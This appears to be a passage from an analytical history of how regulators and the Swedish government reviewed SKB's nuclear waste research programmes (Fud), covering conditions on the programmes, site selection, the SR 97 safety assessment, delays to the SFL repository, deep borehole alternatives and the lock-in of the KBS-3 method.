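| New content | Siting criteria; design premises; how early decisions limit later ones; systems analysis; safety assessment; low- and intermediate-level waste | Logistics for waste from dismantled reactors |
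| More detail | Alternative methods, including the option of building no repository | SFL; long-term supply of skilled staff |
| Consultation with the regulator | Site investigations | Decommissioning plans; how to report research on licensed facilities |
| Form of reporting | Collected background material for municipalities | Clearer structure; keeping that structure; openness; continued reporting on the preservation of information |
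| General | Not binding themselves to one method too early | Careful consideration of the reviewers' other comments |

None of the ten requirements in the right-hand column calls for an experiment or a new analysis of whether a repository would be safe. The requirements on Fud 92 and Fud 95 were more demanding. SKB had to provide analyses that it had not yet presented, and the government wanted a safety assessment before SKB started investigating sites.

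Even in the 1990s the government did not always go as far as its regulator wished. For Fud 95, SKI proposed a formal condition under section 12 requiring SKB to present a comprehensive safety assessment, and have independent Swedish and international experts review it, before starting site investigations. According to Löfgren and Andersson, the government wrote that such an assessment "should" be complete by then. They treat this as a requirement, so Fud 95 is listed above among the programmes accepted with conditions or similar requirements. They do not mention the expert review in their account of the decision.

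In 2018, by contrast, the government went further than SSM had recommended. SSM had only asked it to urge SKB to consider the comments on Fud 2016. *Fud-program 2019* (Ekeroth, 2019), a set of SKB slides for SSM and the other reviewing bodies, records that the government instead set conditions on SFL, waste logistics, skills and openness. So the government does more than approve the regulator's recommendations, although what it added in 2018 was still mostly about reporting.

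The change came partly because much of the basic research was finished and partly because the hard questions came to be handled in licensing. SSM wrote in 2017 that its review of Fud 2016 would not anticipate the outcome of SKB's licence applications, which it was examining at the same time. The most demanding recent requirement on research also came with a licence. Stockholms universitet's *Yttrande avseende Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s Fud-program 2025* (2025) lists five uncertainties about the copper canister that SKB has to address under its 2022 licence for the spent fuel repository, including corrosion in oxygen-free water and the effects of radiation. The decision on Fud 2022, made almost two years after the licence, contained no comparable requirement.

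The reviews have also become smaller. SSM's *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2019* (2020) has 228 pages and lists a working group of 23. The review of Fud 2025 has 74 pages and a working group of 11. The programme itself is shorter, which explains some of the reduction, but later readers still have less published criticism from SSM to check.

The environmental group MKG sees the lighter conditions as a failure. Its *Government gives a go-ahead to SKB's R&D programme* describes the Fud process as the state's opportunity to control SKB's research and says the government missed it again with Fud 2022, despite open questions about the copper and the clay. The conditions support that description, but they don't show that the research went without direction, because the state could still make demands in the licensing procedure, where the sanctions for ignoring them are stronger.

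### What SKB did with the conditions on Fud 2022

The first of the government's three conditions of December 2023 required SKB to ask for SSM's views on how Fud 2025 should present research on facilities that already had a licence. SKB held three meetings with SSM, which has records of them. Fud 2025 describes them as information meetings, which is not quite the same as asking for SSM's views, but SSM was content. Afterwards SKB simplified the programme and cut the detail on the licensed facilities. In a passage that Stockholm University quotes, SKB wrote that this shift was in line with its own view. The condition may therefore have allowed SKB to make a change it already wanted.

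The second condition was that SKB should continue to report on how it would preserve information for later generations. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's review of Fud 2025 has a section on this. Its review of Fud 2019 also had one, so the condition protected an existing part of the programme. The condition could still be useful if SKB would otherwise have dropped the subject when it shortened the programme, but there is no evidence that it planned to.

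Under the third condition, SKB and the owners had to carefully consider the remaining comments from SSM and the Nuclear Waste Council. Fud 2025 reviews those comments in its introduction. SSM concluded that SKB had taken account of the comments in all essential respects, but Stockholm University could not tell from the programme how far SKB had considered and answered the council's points. For example, the council had asked for better non-destructive testing of every part of the canister, but the university found no such work in the programme. The university also found no overall account of how SKB would develop its safety assessment, which Fud 2022 had also lacked.

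MKG adds that in its November 2023 comments to the government on the reviews of Fud 2022, SKB supported everything SSM had written and did not mention the council's opinion. MKG is a critic of SKB, but anyone with the document can check this claim. The council had closed by then and could not ask SKB for a better answer, which left SSM to judge whether SKB had considered another body's advice.

SKB once answered such doubts with a background report, published together with Fud 89, that collected the comments on Fud 86 and gave SKB's replies. A similar report with Fud 2025 would have let Stockholm University see which of the council's proposals SKB had rejected, and why.

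SSM found in 2026 that SKB had met all three conditions on Fud 2022. It had reached the same conclusion about the conditions on Fud 2013 and Fud 2016, and about those on Fud 2019, according to a passage that the environmental association Milkas (2025) quotes in its comments. SKB has thus passed all four checks. This is a good record of formal compliance, but conditions as mild as those on Fud 2022 would be hard to fail. The record would be better evidence of whether the conditions steer SKB if at least one had required it to do something burdensome that it had previously declined to do.

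### The dispute about openness in 2025

Fud 2025 was shorter, but twenty organisations still commented on it, compared with thirteen on Fud 2019 and twenty-three on Fud 2016, including two that missed the deadline. Several of the twenty said they now had less to comment on.

In comments drafted by three professors, Stockholm University wrote that SKB no longer presented detailed plans, which made the programme less open and harder to review. The Geological Survey of Sweden found the programme less detailed and less transparent than Fud 2022 and had difficulty judging how SKB had chosen between possible research areas. The Swedish Geotechnical Institute called the programme pared down and general. The institute could not see why SKB had chosen the research planned for the coming years or how SKB would deal with the remaining uncertainties.

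These criticisms were specific, and some of the critics also praised SKB's work. The Geological Survey praised the quality of SKB's research and its importance for Swedish geoscience. Stockholm University thought SKB had a well-considered strategy for studying surface ecosystems, and called its recent results on corrosion important. The Geotechnical Institute understood why SKB had cut the detail, since SKB had submitted a safety report and more detailed investigation programmes elsewhere. It suggested that SKB add a short explanation of how the results so far had reduced uncertainty and led to the next studies.

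The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, by contrast, found the programme well structured and detailed. Its judgement deserves weight because it too has the expertise to assess research. But the two bodies may disagree less than it seems, because the academy praised the description and the logic of the proposals, while the Geological Survey complained about the choice between research areas. A programme can describe current work clearly and still give an outsider too little information to judge whether SKB should have chosen other work.

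Supporters of nuclear power also wanted more information. The Swedish Nuclear Society and Women in Nuclear liked the programme's structure but asked for a somewhat clearer account of what SKB had done since receiving the two licences. They had no evident wish to make trouble for SKB, so their request is some of the best evidence that the programme had become harder to follow. The county administrative board in Kalmar wanted the programmes to keep covering licensed facilities, partly to give the public insight into them.

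SSM says it now checks the licensed facilities through ordinary supervision and step-by-step approvals rather than through the Fud programme, which it regards mainly as a strategic tool for facilities still under development. SKB similarly says it wants to avoid duplicate review.

This addresses the worry that nobody will check the research, but not the complaint that outsiders no longer can. SSM can read SKB's internal reports, while a university has to rely on what SKB publishes or what SSM sends out for comment. Milkas asked for the safety reports to go out for consultation too, and wanted the environmental court, municipalities and the public to examine them. Stockholm University made the narrower proposal that SKB describe its research on the five canister questions in detail in the Fud programme, because outside experts' views could help SSM even if SSM did not settle those questions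 in the Fud review.

The government had made openness a condition after Fud 2016 and called continued openness very important in its decision on Fud 2022. Its instruction to consult SSM on how to report licensed activities then led to a programme that several expert bodies found less open. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the review had limited staff and SFL needed attention. But it shows that one requirement can change a programme in a way that another was meant to prevent.

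### Would SKB have done the same without the reviews?

Söderberg asks whether outside scrutiny led to concrete changes in the KBS-3 method that would not otherwise have happened. He answers that strong criticism would very probably have sent the work in another direction, but that the reviews never contained such criticism. The reviewers supported SKB's main approach and asked it to study subjects such as copper corrosion, groundwater flow and the properties of bentonite in more depth. Söderberg thinks this gave SKB a better understanding of basic questions and made it easier to fulfil its duty to do comprehensive research.

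Söderberg knows the system unusually well because he headed SKN while it reviewed Fud 86 and Fud 89. He also wrote the history for SKB, which wanted it as background to its licence applications, so he had reasons to think well of both the reviewers and SKB. The larger problem is that his answer covers what would have happened if the reviewers had been harsher, not what SKB would have done without any review. SKB needed to understand copper and clay to get a licence, whether or not Fud reviewers told it to study them.

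SKI's request for a study of repository depth is a better test, because it is easy to follow over time. In 1979 SKI wrote that nobody had sufficiently investigated the advantages and disadvantages of different depths. It repeated the point in 1984 and again in its comments on Fud 86 and Fud 89. In Fud 95 SKB referred to a special study of depths down to 2,000 metres, which concluded that the benefits of going deeper did not outweigh the difficulties of building the repository and investigating the rock. The study came almost sixteen years after the first request. Löfgren and Andersson do not say whether SKI's persistence produced the study or SKB needed it anyway to defend its choice of about 500 metres.

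The effect of SKN's proposal for a demonstration stage is easier to trace. SKN suggested that SKB should plan a facility for perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the fuel, and in December 1990 the government asked SKB to examine the idea. In Fud 92 SKB proposed building the repository in two stages and evaluating the first, with about a tenth of the canisters, before continuing. Söderberg says that SKB was responding to comments on the previous programme. SKI, which had by then taken over from SKN, called the word "demonstration" misleading because even a demonstration repository would commit SKB heavily to its site. SKB kept the idea in Fud 95 and Fud 98 but later replaced it with an ordinary period of trial operation. The review process probably did change SKB's plans for a time, but the change concerned how to build and start the repository more than what to research.

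The evidence that reviews and government decisions caused changes is strongest for the programme document itself. After SKI asked in 2002 for a clearer account of the remaining work, SKB (2004) appended a plan of action to Fud 2004 and gave SKI's request as the reason. SKI then found the plan incomplete. The government's condition on Fud 2013 had a larger effect, as SKB reorganised Fud 2016 to meet the government's demand for a clearer structure and a better explanation of how SKB planned, justified and evaluated its research. In 2020 SSM described two chapters from that reorganisation as especially important because they connected SKB's long-term strategy with its planned studies. Having to justify each study may have led SKB to drop weak ones or add missing ones, but neither SKB nor SSM gives an example.

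Other requests seem to have had no effect. SKI wanted SKB to take reprocessed waste into account in its research after Fud 86, but Löfgren and Andersson mention no such work in Fud 89. They also record that SKB stopped studying one alternative design against the advice of SKN and KASAM. SKB itself proposed the largest new research facility of the period, the underground laboratory at Äspö, and the reviewers supported it.

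By 2010 there were so many comments that SSM hired a consultancy to collect the important ones. SSM (2010) sorts the regulators' comments on the programmes from 1986 to 2007 by subject, from fuel and canisters to climate, with a separate category for questions left over from consultations. A list like this lets readers match each request with SKB's later work, but a match cannot show whether SKB already intended to do that work.

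## Reviews that changed the work on siting, safety assessment and long-lived waste

SKB's earlier plans can show whether it already intended to do the work it was asked to do. Enough plans have been published to check this for three subjects: the search for a site for the spent fuel, the safety assessment that preceded drilling at the candidate sites, and SFL, the planned repository for long-lived waste.

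### How Fud 92 led to a plan for choosing a site

In Fud 92, SKB aimed to place the first 5 to 10 per cent of the spent fuel in a repository in 2008, about fifteen years later, but it did not yet have a site. SKI accepted the general direction, but in its opinion of March 1993 it asked for technical criteria for choosing the site and a plan for working out what the canister had to withstand. It also wanted a complete safety assessment before SKB began detailed investigations, the underground work at the chosen site that would be the first stage of construction.

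These proposals shaped the government's decision of 16 December 1993. The government found that Fud 92 met section 12 and accepted that KBS-3 might be a reasonable choice for the first stage. But it told SKB not to commit to any method before presenting a thorough analysis of the safety questions, and it ordered a supplement on four points. SKB responded in August 1994 with *Treatment and Final Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1994).

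| What the government asked for | SKB's answer in August 1994 | How others judged or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and methods for choosing a site | Four groups of siting factors; feasibility studies in 5 to 10 municipalities; two full site investigations | The government made the factors a starting point for the search; KASAM found them too general |
| A programme for specifying the design of the encapsulation plant and the repository | Design in steps, with the canister's weight and dimensions fixed before underground work begins | SKI saw more work to do on the canister requirements |
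| A programme for safety assessments | One report before building the encapsulation plant, another after the site investigations | SKI saw more work to do; the government asked for an analysis of the whole system |
| An analysis of how early decisions affect later ones | An account of when SKB would commit fuel and money, and what it would cost to turn back | KASAM returned to the question in 1996 |

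SKB grouped its siting factors under safety, technology, land and environment, and society. Early in the search, it would look for a large area of common rock with few major fracture zones and no minerals likely to interest a mining company. Local support and good transport were secondary advantages. SKB could later abandon a site if it found valuable ores or oxidising groundwater, which would corrode the copper canisters.

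The supplement also set the order of the work. General studies would cover the whole country. Feasibility studies, which rely mostly on existing information about the rock, would then show whether a municipality had promising areas. After that, SKB would drill deep boreholes at two sites and apply to start underground work at one of them.

On the fourth point, SKB answered that it would not seal any fuel in canisters before 2007 and could retrieve the roughly 400 canisters of the first stage for about 600 million kronor. By the end of that stage, however, it would have invested about 5 billion kronor, 4 billion of it before filling the first canister. SKB also wrote that it expected to go on to the full repository. Because SKB would spend most of the money before there were any results to evaluate, a reviewer who wanted to influence the choice of method had to do so long before the evaluation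 that SKB promised at the end of the first stage.

SKI concluded that the supplement contained most of what the government had asked for. On 18 May 1995 the government made the siting factors a starting point for the rest of the search. It also asked SKB for a general siting study and a safety analysis of the whole disposal system. *Kärnavfall* (1996), KASAM's opinion on Fud 95, was more critical of the factors. SKB had not always said what it expected to know about each factor at each stage, or which values it would accept, and a factor without a limit cannot rule out any site.

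Much of this work would have gone ahead without the decision. SKB needed a site, and it had been in contact with the municipality of Storuman about a feasibility study since October 1992, five months before SKI's opinion. The government requested a general siting study in May 1995, but the plan of August 1994 had already scheduled it for 1995. SKB called the supplement a natural step in its planning. Early protests were another reason SKB looked for willing municipalities. Protesters at Almunge had stopped a test drilling before it was ten metres deep, and SKB later wrote that, of all the early protests, this one had probably mattered most to the company.

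The supplement probably made SKB commit publicly, earlier and in more detail, to an order of work and a list of factors. KASAM could then check the next programme against them. In 1996 KASAM complained that SKB had not compared northern with southern Sweden, or the coast with the interior, and recommended more regional studies. SKB included county-by-county studies and a section on those two comparisons in Fud 98. SKB had intended since 1994 to place its sites in a regional and national context, so some of this work was likely anyway, but KASAM's criticism is a plausible reason why the two comparisons were included.

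### What became of the 2008 target

The search largely followed the 1994 plan. SKB carried out feasibility studies in Storuman and Malå, and Storuman dropped out after a referendum. SKB's conference paper *The Next Step in the Swedish Program* (Hedman, 2000) reports that six more municipalities were taking part by early 2000. That made eight in total, within the plan's range of five to ten. In 2002 SKB started two site investigations, at Forsmark and at Laxemar/Simpevarp near Oskarshamn, both close to nuclear power plants.

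In Fud 95, SKB planned to apply in 2002 for permission to start underground work. It did not apply for the repository licence until 2011, and the government took more than ten years to grant it. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's summary of Fud 2025, SKB now expects to start shipping sealed fuel to the repository in the 2030s, which would be at least 22 years later than originally planned.

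The programme reviews account for little of this delay. SKB took eight months to write the supplement and the government accepted it nine months later, while work in Storuman continued. KASAM had called the six-year timetable in Fud 92 unrealistic because so much work remained before SKB could present an adequate basis for the decisions. It also thought municipalities hesitated because nobody had made clear when the government could override a local veto. KASAM was right about the timetable, but its warning had little visible effect. In Fud 95, SKB still planned to apply for the encapsulation plant around the end of 1997.

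KASAM also objected to that date, because the government would have to decide on the plant without data from any candidate site. It wanted SKB to submit the application together with the one for underground work. By 2000 SKB planned to apply for the plant once site investigations had started, which partly met KASAM's request. SKB may have changed the date in response to KASAM, but ordinary delays would have had the same result. The government licensed the plant and the repository on the same day in January 2022, as SKB notes in its account of the licensing.

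### A safety assessment before the drilling

The best evidence that a review steered SKB comes from the stage just before the site investigations. SKB needed a licence to begin underground work but not to drill from the surface. In a paper on the siting process, SKB described the decision to start site investigations as important in practice though not in law. Licensing rules therefore can't explain why SKB presented so much material before starting them.

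In 1993 SKI wanted a safety assessment before the underground work, but in its opinion on Fud 95 it wanted one a stage earlier, before the site investigations. The government agreed in December 1996, and SKB started work on the assessment that month. SKB published it in late 1999 as Safety Report 97, usually called SR 97. SR 97 examined how three hypothetical KBS-3 repositories would perform after closure, using data on the rock and the surface from three places in Sweden.

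SKB would have produced some assessment anyway. Its 1994 plan included one that would use general geological information and preliminary site data, much as SR 97 did. SKB intended to finish that assessment before construction of the encapsulation plant, and it might have appeared earlier than SR 97 if SKB had kept to its plan of applying for the plant around the end of 1997. The review of Fud 95 seems to have changed the assessment's purpose by making it part of the basis for deciding whether to drill. In its paper on the siting process, SKB says that the material it planned to present before the site investigations was based partly on the government's Fud 95 decision. This statement from the reviewed company is stronger evidence of the review's influence than a match between a request and a later report.

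Municipalities that might host the repository were pressing in the same direction. They wanted the authorities and the government to endorse the disposal method again before the search went further, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *An International Peer Review of Safety Report 97* (2000). SKB needed their consent, so it had a reason to produce a convincing assessment even without a request from the government. Local pressure alone would not explain why SKB linked the assessment to the Fud 95 decision, but it may explain why SKB did not resist that decision.

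The wording of the request makes it unclear when it was first made. The OECD agency records that the government had asked SKB to demonstrate that KBS-3 had "good prospects" of meeting the requirements that SKI and the Radiation Protection Institute (SSI) had specified in recent years. SKI (1999) used nearly the same words in its opinion on Fud 98, adopted on 8 April 1999, when SKB had been working on SR 97 for more than two years. Either SKI was repeating an earlier request, or SKB adjusted the stated purpose of the report while writing it. The Swedish version is also milder, since SKI asked SKB only to show that the method probably had good prospects.

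In the same opinion, SKI proposed that SKB should not start site investigations until the government had approved additional material, including a thorough safety assessment of KBS-3 and a fuller analysis of the alternatives to it. SKI also found that SKB had so far met section 12, so it could ask for a halt before the next step without declaring the programme inadequate.

In response to the government's decision on Fud 98, SKB published a further report, *Samlad redovisning av metod, platsval och program inför platsundersökningsskedet*, in December 2000. SKB wrote in the preface that the report contained the additional accounts the government had requested on alternative methods, the basis for choosing sites and the programme for investigating them. SKB described the report as its basis for the decisions needed before the investigations could begin. The government decided on this material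 in 2001, and SKB started drilling the following year.

Here too SKB had its own reasons, since it needed to name its candidate sites and explain them to the municipalities. In early 2000 Hedman described the report as part of SKB's plan to win acceptance by 2001. Without the reviews, SKB would presumably still have published its choice of sites and a drilling programme. It would have been less likely to put the method, the sites and the programme before the government together, and to wait for a decision that the law did not clearly require before it started drilling.

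After the government had considered Fud 98, SKI concluded that SR 97 should also have an international review. SKI could commission this without a condition, and asked the Nuclear Energy Agency to assemble a group of experts, who worked from December 1999 to May 2000. At the end of January they sent SKB more than 200 questions, followed by three more sets in February, then met its staff at a workshop in Stockholm. SKI and SSI carried out their own review of SR 97 at the same time. The agency's experts were to comment only on technical matters, not on compliance with Swedish rules, so SKI and SSI alone would decide whether to endorse the report.

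The experts considered the KBS-3 concept sound and found nothing that SKB had to resolve before it investigated sites. They were more critical of how SKB had made its case. SR 97 gave no formal justification for the scenarios it analysed, and readers could not always tell why SKB had called a value "realistic" or "pessimistic". The experts also advised SKB to reconsider how it built probability distributions from small amounts of data. SR 97 was SKB's first full safety assessment in more than a decade, and the experts recommended carrying out such assessments more often.

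The experts also criticised SR 97 because they saw no link between its results and the criteria for choosing a site, although SKB was separately documenting which site data it needed. KASAM had asked in 1996 for the safety analysis to help define the siting factors before the site investigations began. The reviewers got their assessment before the drilling, but it did not yet help define those factors, which was one of the main things KASAM had wanted it for.

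### Why SFL has moved so slowly

In the 1990s the reviewers wanted SKB to do more before it took the next step, but on SFL, the planned repository for other long-lived waste, they have mainly wanted it to proceed with the work. In 1994 SKB still planned to put this waste in a separate area of the spent fuel repository during the second stage. SFL later became its own project and still has no site. SKB analysed its safety in the late 1990s and again in a 2019 evaluation, which came three years later than SKB had first promised.

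The evaluation gave SSM something definite to review, and the three reviews since then can be compared point by point.

| Subject | Review of Fud 2019 | Review of Fud 2022 | Review of Fud 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design | SKB should consider stronger barriers, mainly for the legacy waste | No plan for how and when SKB will develop the design | SKB should make its plans concrete in Fud 2028 |
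| Siting factors | They should separate requirements from wishes | The need for development essentially remains | The need for development essentially remains |
| Knowledge of the waste | SKB should reduce the uncertainties, also for the legacy waste | Much of the legacy waste is poorly characterised | Progress is hard to identify |
| SKB's plans | Formal consultation to begin within the period | Lower priority; site in the mid-2030s, trial operation in the 2050s | Overall plan unchanged |

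In 2020 SSM could not tell whether the proposed design would protect people and the environment for as long as necessary, but it supported SKB's plan to start formal consultations on SFL with agencies and municipalities. Two and a half years later SKB instead gave SFL lower priority than its other projects and postponed most of the work, apart from characterising the legacy waste.

SSM's *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2022* (2023) states unusually bluntly that SKB had described the remaining research in much the same words as in Fud 2019 and did not appear to have considered SSM's earlier comments on SFL when planning it. Yet the review's summary says that SKB had taken account of the comments from SSM and the Nuclear Waste Council in all essential respects. Both statements can be true, because SFL was only one of many subjects. But the general verdict is a poor measure of the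 comments' influence, since SKB could receive it while leaving aside those on SFL, the facility where most remained to be decided.

Some of those comments concerned questions that research on the other repositories would not answer. SKB planned to study bentonite clay in a common programme that started from the needs of the spent fuel repository. SSM agreed that much of this work would be useful. But in SFL the clay would be the main barrier around the legacy waste, and SSM wanted SKB to identify what was special about that use, because it thought SKB needed to know this before setting site criteria. SSM made a similar point about how the concrete barrier would change over time.

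SSM also worried that SKB might narrow the choice of site too early. SKB based its timetable on putting SFL at a site it already knows, and expects a further delay if it investigates others more thoroughly. But SFL will be much smaller than the spent fuel repository and its waste does not give off heat, so smaller bodies of rock could be suitable, including rock that conducts heat less well. The site matters more for SFL than for short-lived waste, because the rock has to provide more of the protection as the concrete and clay degrade.

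The government's three conditions on Fud 2022 did not mention SFL, and in Fud 2025 SKB again repeated most of its earlier account. The municipality of Östhammar asked for clearer progress and warned that SFL could open much later than the 2050s. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten agreed that SKB should report progress more clearly. It noted that SKB's timetable makes Fud 2028 the last programme before the search for a site begins.

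For that reason SSM proposed in March 2026 that the government require SKB to consult it before Fud 2028. In the opinion that Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten sent to the government, SKB would have to use the consultation to report on three things:

- its plans for further technical development
- its strategy and criteria for finding a site
- its work on acceptance criteria, the rules for what waste SFL may receive and in what form.

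If the government adopted this condition when it approved Fud 2025, SSM can object to the plans before SKB finishes the next programme. But SKB could comply by presenting its plans, even if they had hardly changed. It met the consultation condition on Fud 2022 by holding three meetings.

Technical difficulty explains some of the slow pace, but doesn't seem to explain all of it. Parts of the legacy waste are packed or treated in ways that make their contents hard to determine, and SKB says it needs to know more about the waste before it can make the design more specific. SSM does not dispute the need for better knowledge, but argues that SKB has to develop the design and the waste requirements together. A stronger barrier could make up for some uncertainty about the contents, and without at least preliminary acceptance criteria, the owners may treat waste in a way that they later have to redo.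 SSM also found that the part of Fud 2025 about radioactive contents included no work on characterising Studsvik's long-lived waste, although SKB had named knowledge of the waste as a main focus.

SKB is also extending SFR while preparing to build the repository and the encapsulation plant for spent fuel. Giving priority to the spent fuel, by far the most radioactive waste, is defensible, and even Östhammar said it understood that SKB had to choose between projects. SSM acknowledged in 2023 that it would be difficult for SKB to develop, license and build everything in parallel, but said that postponing the work did not remove the need for a plan. Three years later, SSM noted that SKB had still not explained how it would find the staff for SFL.

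The biggest difference from the 1990s is probably that SKB is in no hurry. In 2000 it wanted to start drilling, so it had a reason to meet a demand for more material first. With SFL it can wait, because the waste can stay in interim storage and a later start postpones large costs. Waiting has some drawbacks, such as having to move steel tanks of waste from Barsebäck to another store before the site there can be cleared, but so far these do not seem to have changed SKB's priorities. The state has little influence over a company that is content to wait if all it can do is withhold consent to the next step.

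A government order with a deadline might work better than SSM's requests. In 1994 SKB produced siting factors for the spent fuel repository eight months after the government ordered them, while SSM has been asking for better siting factors for SFL since 2020. The 1994 factors were rough, and SKB could write them quickly because it had studied Swedish rock since the 1970s, but it now knows far more about possible sites.

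### A fairer sample of demands

Cases like these can show that reviews are able to influence research and suggest when they are likely to, but not how often they do. The siting plan and SR 97 are well documented partly because their reviews had an effect, while a request that SKB ignored may survive as one sentence in an old opinion. SFL helps balance these examples, but it is also easy to find, because SSM kept making the same points.

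A fairer method is to track every recommendation from one review. KASAM ended its opinion on Fud 95 with seven recommendations to SKB, and the documents from the following four years show, at least roughly, what happened to each.

| What KASAM recommended in 1996 | The position by the end of 2000 |
|---|---|
| Keep describing how SKB will apply the principles of radiation protection | SR 97 estimated the risk using SKB's own reading of new rules; the international experts found the meaning of the result uncertain |
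| Prepare an integrated safety analysis of the whole disposal system as soon as possible | SR 97 covered the repository after closure; a systems analysis followed in the supplement to Fud 98 |
| Make the safety analysis easier to follow | The experts found SR 97 generally well written but wanted better traceability and transparency |
| Define the siting factors and how SKB will use them at each stage | The experts saw no clear link between SR 97 and the siting criteria |
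| Carry out general siting studies on a regional scale | SKB presented county studies in Fud 98 |
| Apply for the encapsulation plant and the underground work at the same time | SKB planned to apply for the plant after site investigations had started |
| Increase peer review of its research | SKI arranged the international review of SR 97 |

SKB had clearly carried out one of the seven recommendations, the regional studies, though it may have intended to do some of that work anyway. It had made partial progress on most of the others. The regulator produced the result for the last one. Another reader might judge a row or two differently, and four years may be too short for some of the recommendations. Still, this record is more modest than SR 97 alone would suggest.

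Even a complete list of recommendations would miss some of the reviews' influence. In his history for SKB, Söderberg describes requests for deeper work on subjects such as retrieving the waste. The effects of these requests are the hardest to trace, because SKB was already working on the subjects and a request could only change how much work it did.

SSM repeatedly asked SKB for a better way to estimate how much of certain hard-to-measure radioactive substances ends up in each part of the SFR repository, because it thought the existing method could misstate how they were distributed. SKB reported in Fud 2025 that it had started work on the problem. It is unclear how much the Fud reviews contributed, because SSM had made the same demand as a supervisor with power to issue orders. SSM also could not tell from the programme what SKB was going to do.

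## Disputes over alternative methods and copper corrosion

Most of the requests traced so far asked SKB to develop part of KBS-3 further, but two older disputes concern KBS-3 itself. Critics have asked whether SKB should instead bury the fuel in boreholes several kilometres deep, and whether copper corrodes in oxygen-free water, which would undermine one of the reasons for choosing copper. SKB had far more to lose by reconsidering these questions than by adding a county study or a safety assessment.

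### Disposal in very deep boreholes

Unlike KBS-3, borehole disposal has no tunnels where people and machines can work. In the version that SKB studied in 1992, a rig on the surface would drill a hole 0.8 metres wide and 4 kilometres deep and line it with a casing to keep the walls from caving in. SKB would then stack canisters in the lower half of the hole, with bentonite around and between them. The canisters would have to be narrow, so Sweden would need three times as many as for KBS-3. SKB (1993) estimated 11,235 canisters in 38 holes.

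The case for boreholes rests mainly on the groundwater. Deep groundwater can be very salty, which makes it heavier than the fresher water above it, so it tends to stay where it is. *VDH*, a comparison of the two methods by Pusch, Mohammed and Knutsson (2014), gives this as the advantage of holes 4 kilometres deep. If a canister leaked, the radioactive substances would dissolve in water that hardly moves, with kilometres of rock above it. KBS-3 depends much more on the canister and the clay. SKB's borehole canister was made of titanium and concrete and would resist corrosion for only about 1,000 years, so a dispute about copper would matter little to such a repository.

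### What SKB studied and why it kept KBS-3

SKB defined the alternatives fairly narrowly from the start. In a background report to Fud 86, SKB wrote that the research should cover different designs for a repository in crystalline rock, other ways of making it safe enough, and their costs. By 1989 it had developed one alternative called WP-Cave, compared it with KBS-3, and dropped it.

The main comparison followed in SKB's *Project on Alternative Systems Study (PASS)* (1992), which compared KBS-3 with deep boreholes and two designs that would place the canisters in long horizontal tunnels. Six experts, all connected to the work of SKB or the Finnish company TVO, compared the technology of the four systems in pairs. All six ranked KBS-3 first and boreholes last. SKB also ranked boreholes last on both cost and long-term safety.

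SKB had several objections to deep boreholes. Some canisters might be damaged on the way down, and nobody could inspect them or the clay afterwards. Once a canister failed, safety would depend almost entirely on the rock, and drilling had reached such depths in only one area of Sweden. Boreholes would also cost about two and a half times as much as KBS-3, or 1.6 times as much if SKB took the fuel assemblies apart and packed the rods more tightly.

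The cost of deep boreholes and the difficulty of placing canisters in them are real drawbacks that more research might not have removed. The safety ranking has weaker support. SKB had modelled how KBS-3 and one of the tunnel designs would perform after closure, but it did not model boreholes because it was clear early on that they would not compete for first place. SKB also acknowledged that stronger barriers in the boreholes were technically feasible, though they would add to the cost of an already expensive method.

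SKB considered whether the experts had subconsciously favoured the most established system. It found little correlation between their detailed scores and concluded that they had reached the same ranking from different starting points. This check would not catch a shared preference for the familiar method, because the six experts could have preferred it for different reasons.

SKB used the comparison to decide what to study next. It kept a lead-filled copper canister as a back-up for its new copper and steel canister, but had no back-up for the repository design. It planned only to follow other methods, to retain and refine what it knew about them. From 1996 a new project, JADE, compared ways of placing canisters within KBS-3, and SKB again chose to stand them in vertical holes.

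After Fud 98, the government asked SKB for more on alternative methods. SKB returned to the older designs in its 2000 report on method and sites, assessing KBS-3, boreholes, WP-Cave and long tunnels against requirements on safety, radiation protection, the environment and the spread of nuclear material. The report also covered longer storage in Clab, reprocessing, and transmutation, which turns long-lived substances into shorter-lived ones. In 2001, the government accepted KBS-3 as the planning premise for the site investigations. SKB covered boreholes again in the supplement to Fud 2007.

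SKB answered every request, but nearly all its work on boreholes was desk studies, and it never drilled a hole to test the method. Meanwhile, it built an underground laboratory at roughly the depth KBS-3 would use. SSM's 2026 review had no section on alternatives.

### The lock-in argument

Critics see this history as lock-in, in which early decisions make a method steadily harder to replace, whether or not it is the best one.

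1. The government approves a method for a limited purpose. In 1984 it found that KBS-3 as a whole was acceptable for safety and radiation protection, when the immediate question was whether two new reactors could start.
2. Other decisions then take the method for granted. The government accepted KBS-3 as the basis for the yearly cost estimates behind the waste fee, and later as the planning premise for the site investigations.
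3. Money and skill gather round the method. SKB built laboratories for it, trained people in it and looked for rock that suited it.
4. SKB compares the rivals with KBS-3 on much thinner evidence, and the lack of evidence counts against them.
5. The next approval relies on that comparison. In its 2022 licence decision the government stated that no alternative method available today could be the best one.

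This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The historian Thomas Hughes used "momentum" to describe how investments in buildings, skills and organisations keep a large technical system moving in one direction.

*The Politics of High-level Nuclear Waste Management in Sweden* (Jonas Anshelm and Vasilis Galis, 2009) contrasts the "confined research" of the industry's experts with the "research in the wild" of environmental groups that taught themselves enough to challenge it. *The Swedish KBS Project* (Mark Elam and Göran Sundqvist, 2011) traces how KBS, which began as a way to get reactors started under the Stipulation Act, came to dominate Swedish waste policy.

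The environmental group Milkas (2025) objects to the government's statement on alternatives, arguing that boreholes at least 3 kilometres deep still need more study. If the objection is right, the statement is true partly because nobody in Sweden developed an alternative. Folkkampanjen, another environmental group, uses the same reasoning when it complains that Fud 2025 took KBS-3 for granted.

In reply, SKB's *Siting of a deep repository*, a background report to Fud 92, points out that the law requires the owners to achieve safe disposal, so SKB must at some point turn a concept into a real facility. It also says that SKB should preserve freedom of choice as far as possible and not exclude other solutions unnecessarily. The plan to build the repository in two stages fitted that aim, though SKB would have spent most of the first stage's money before it had any results.

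The regulators have a better reply. They asked for a safety assessment and more on the alternatives before the site investigations, and accepting KBS-3 for planning purposes left the final decision to the licensing procedure. The law also does not require the owners to develop several methods to the same level. Doing so would have cost a great deal, and electricity customers would probably have paid for much of it.

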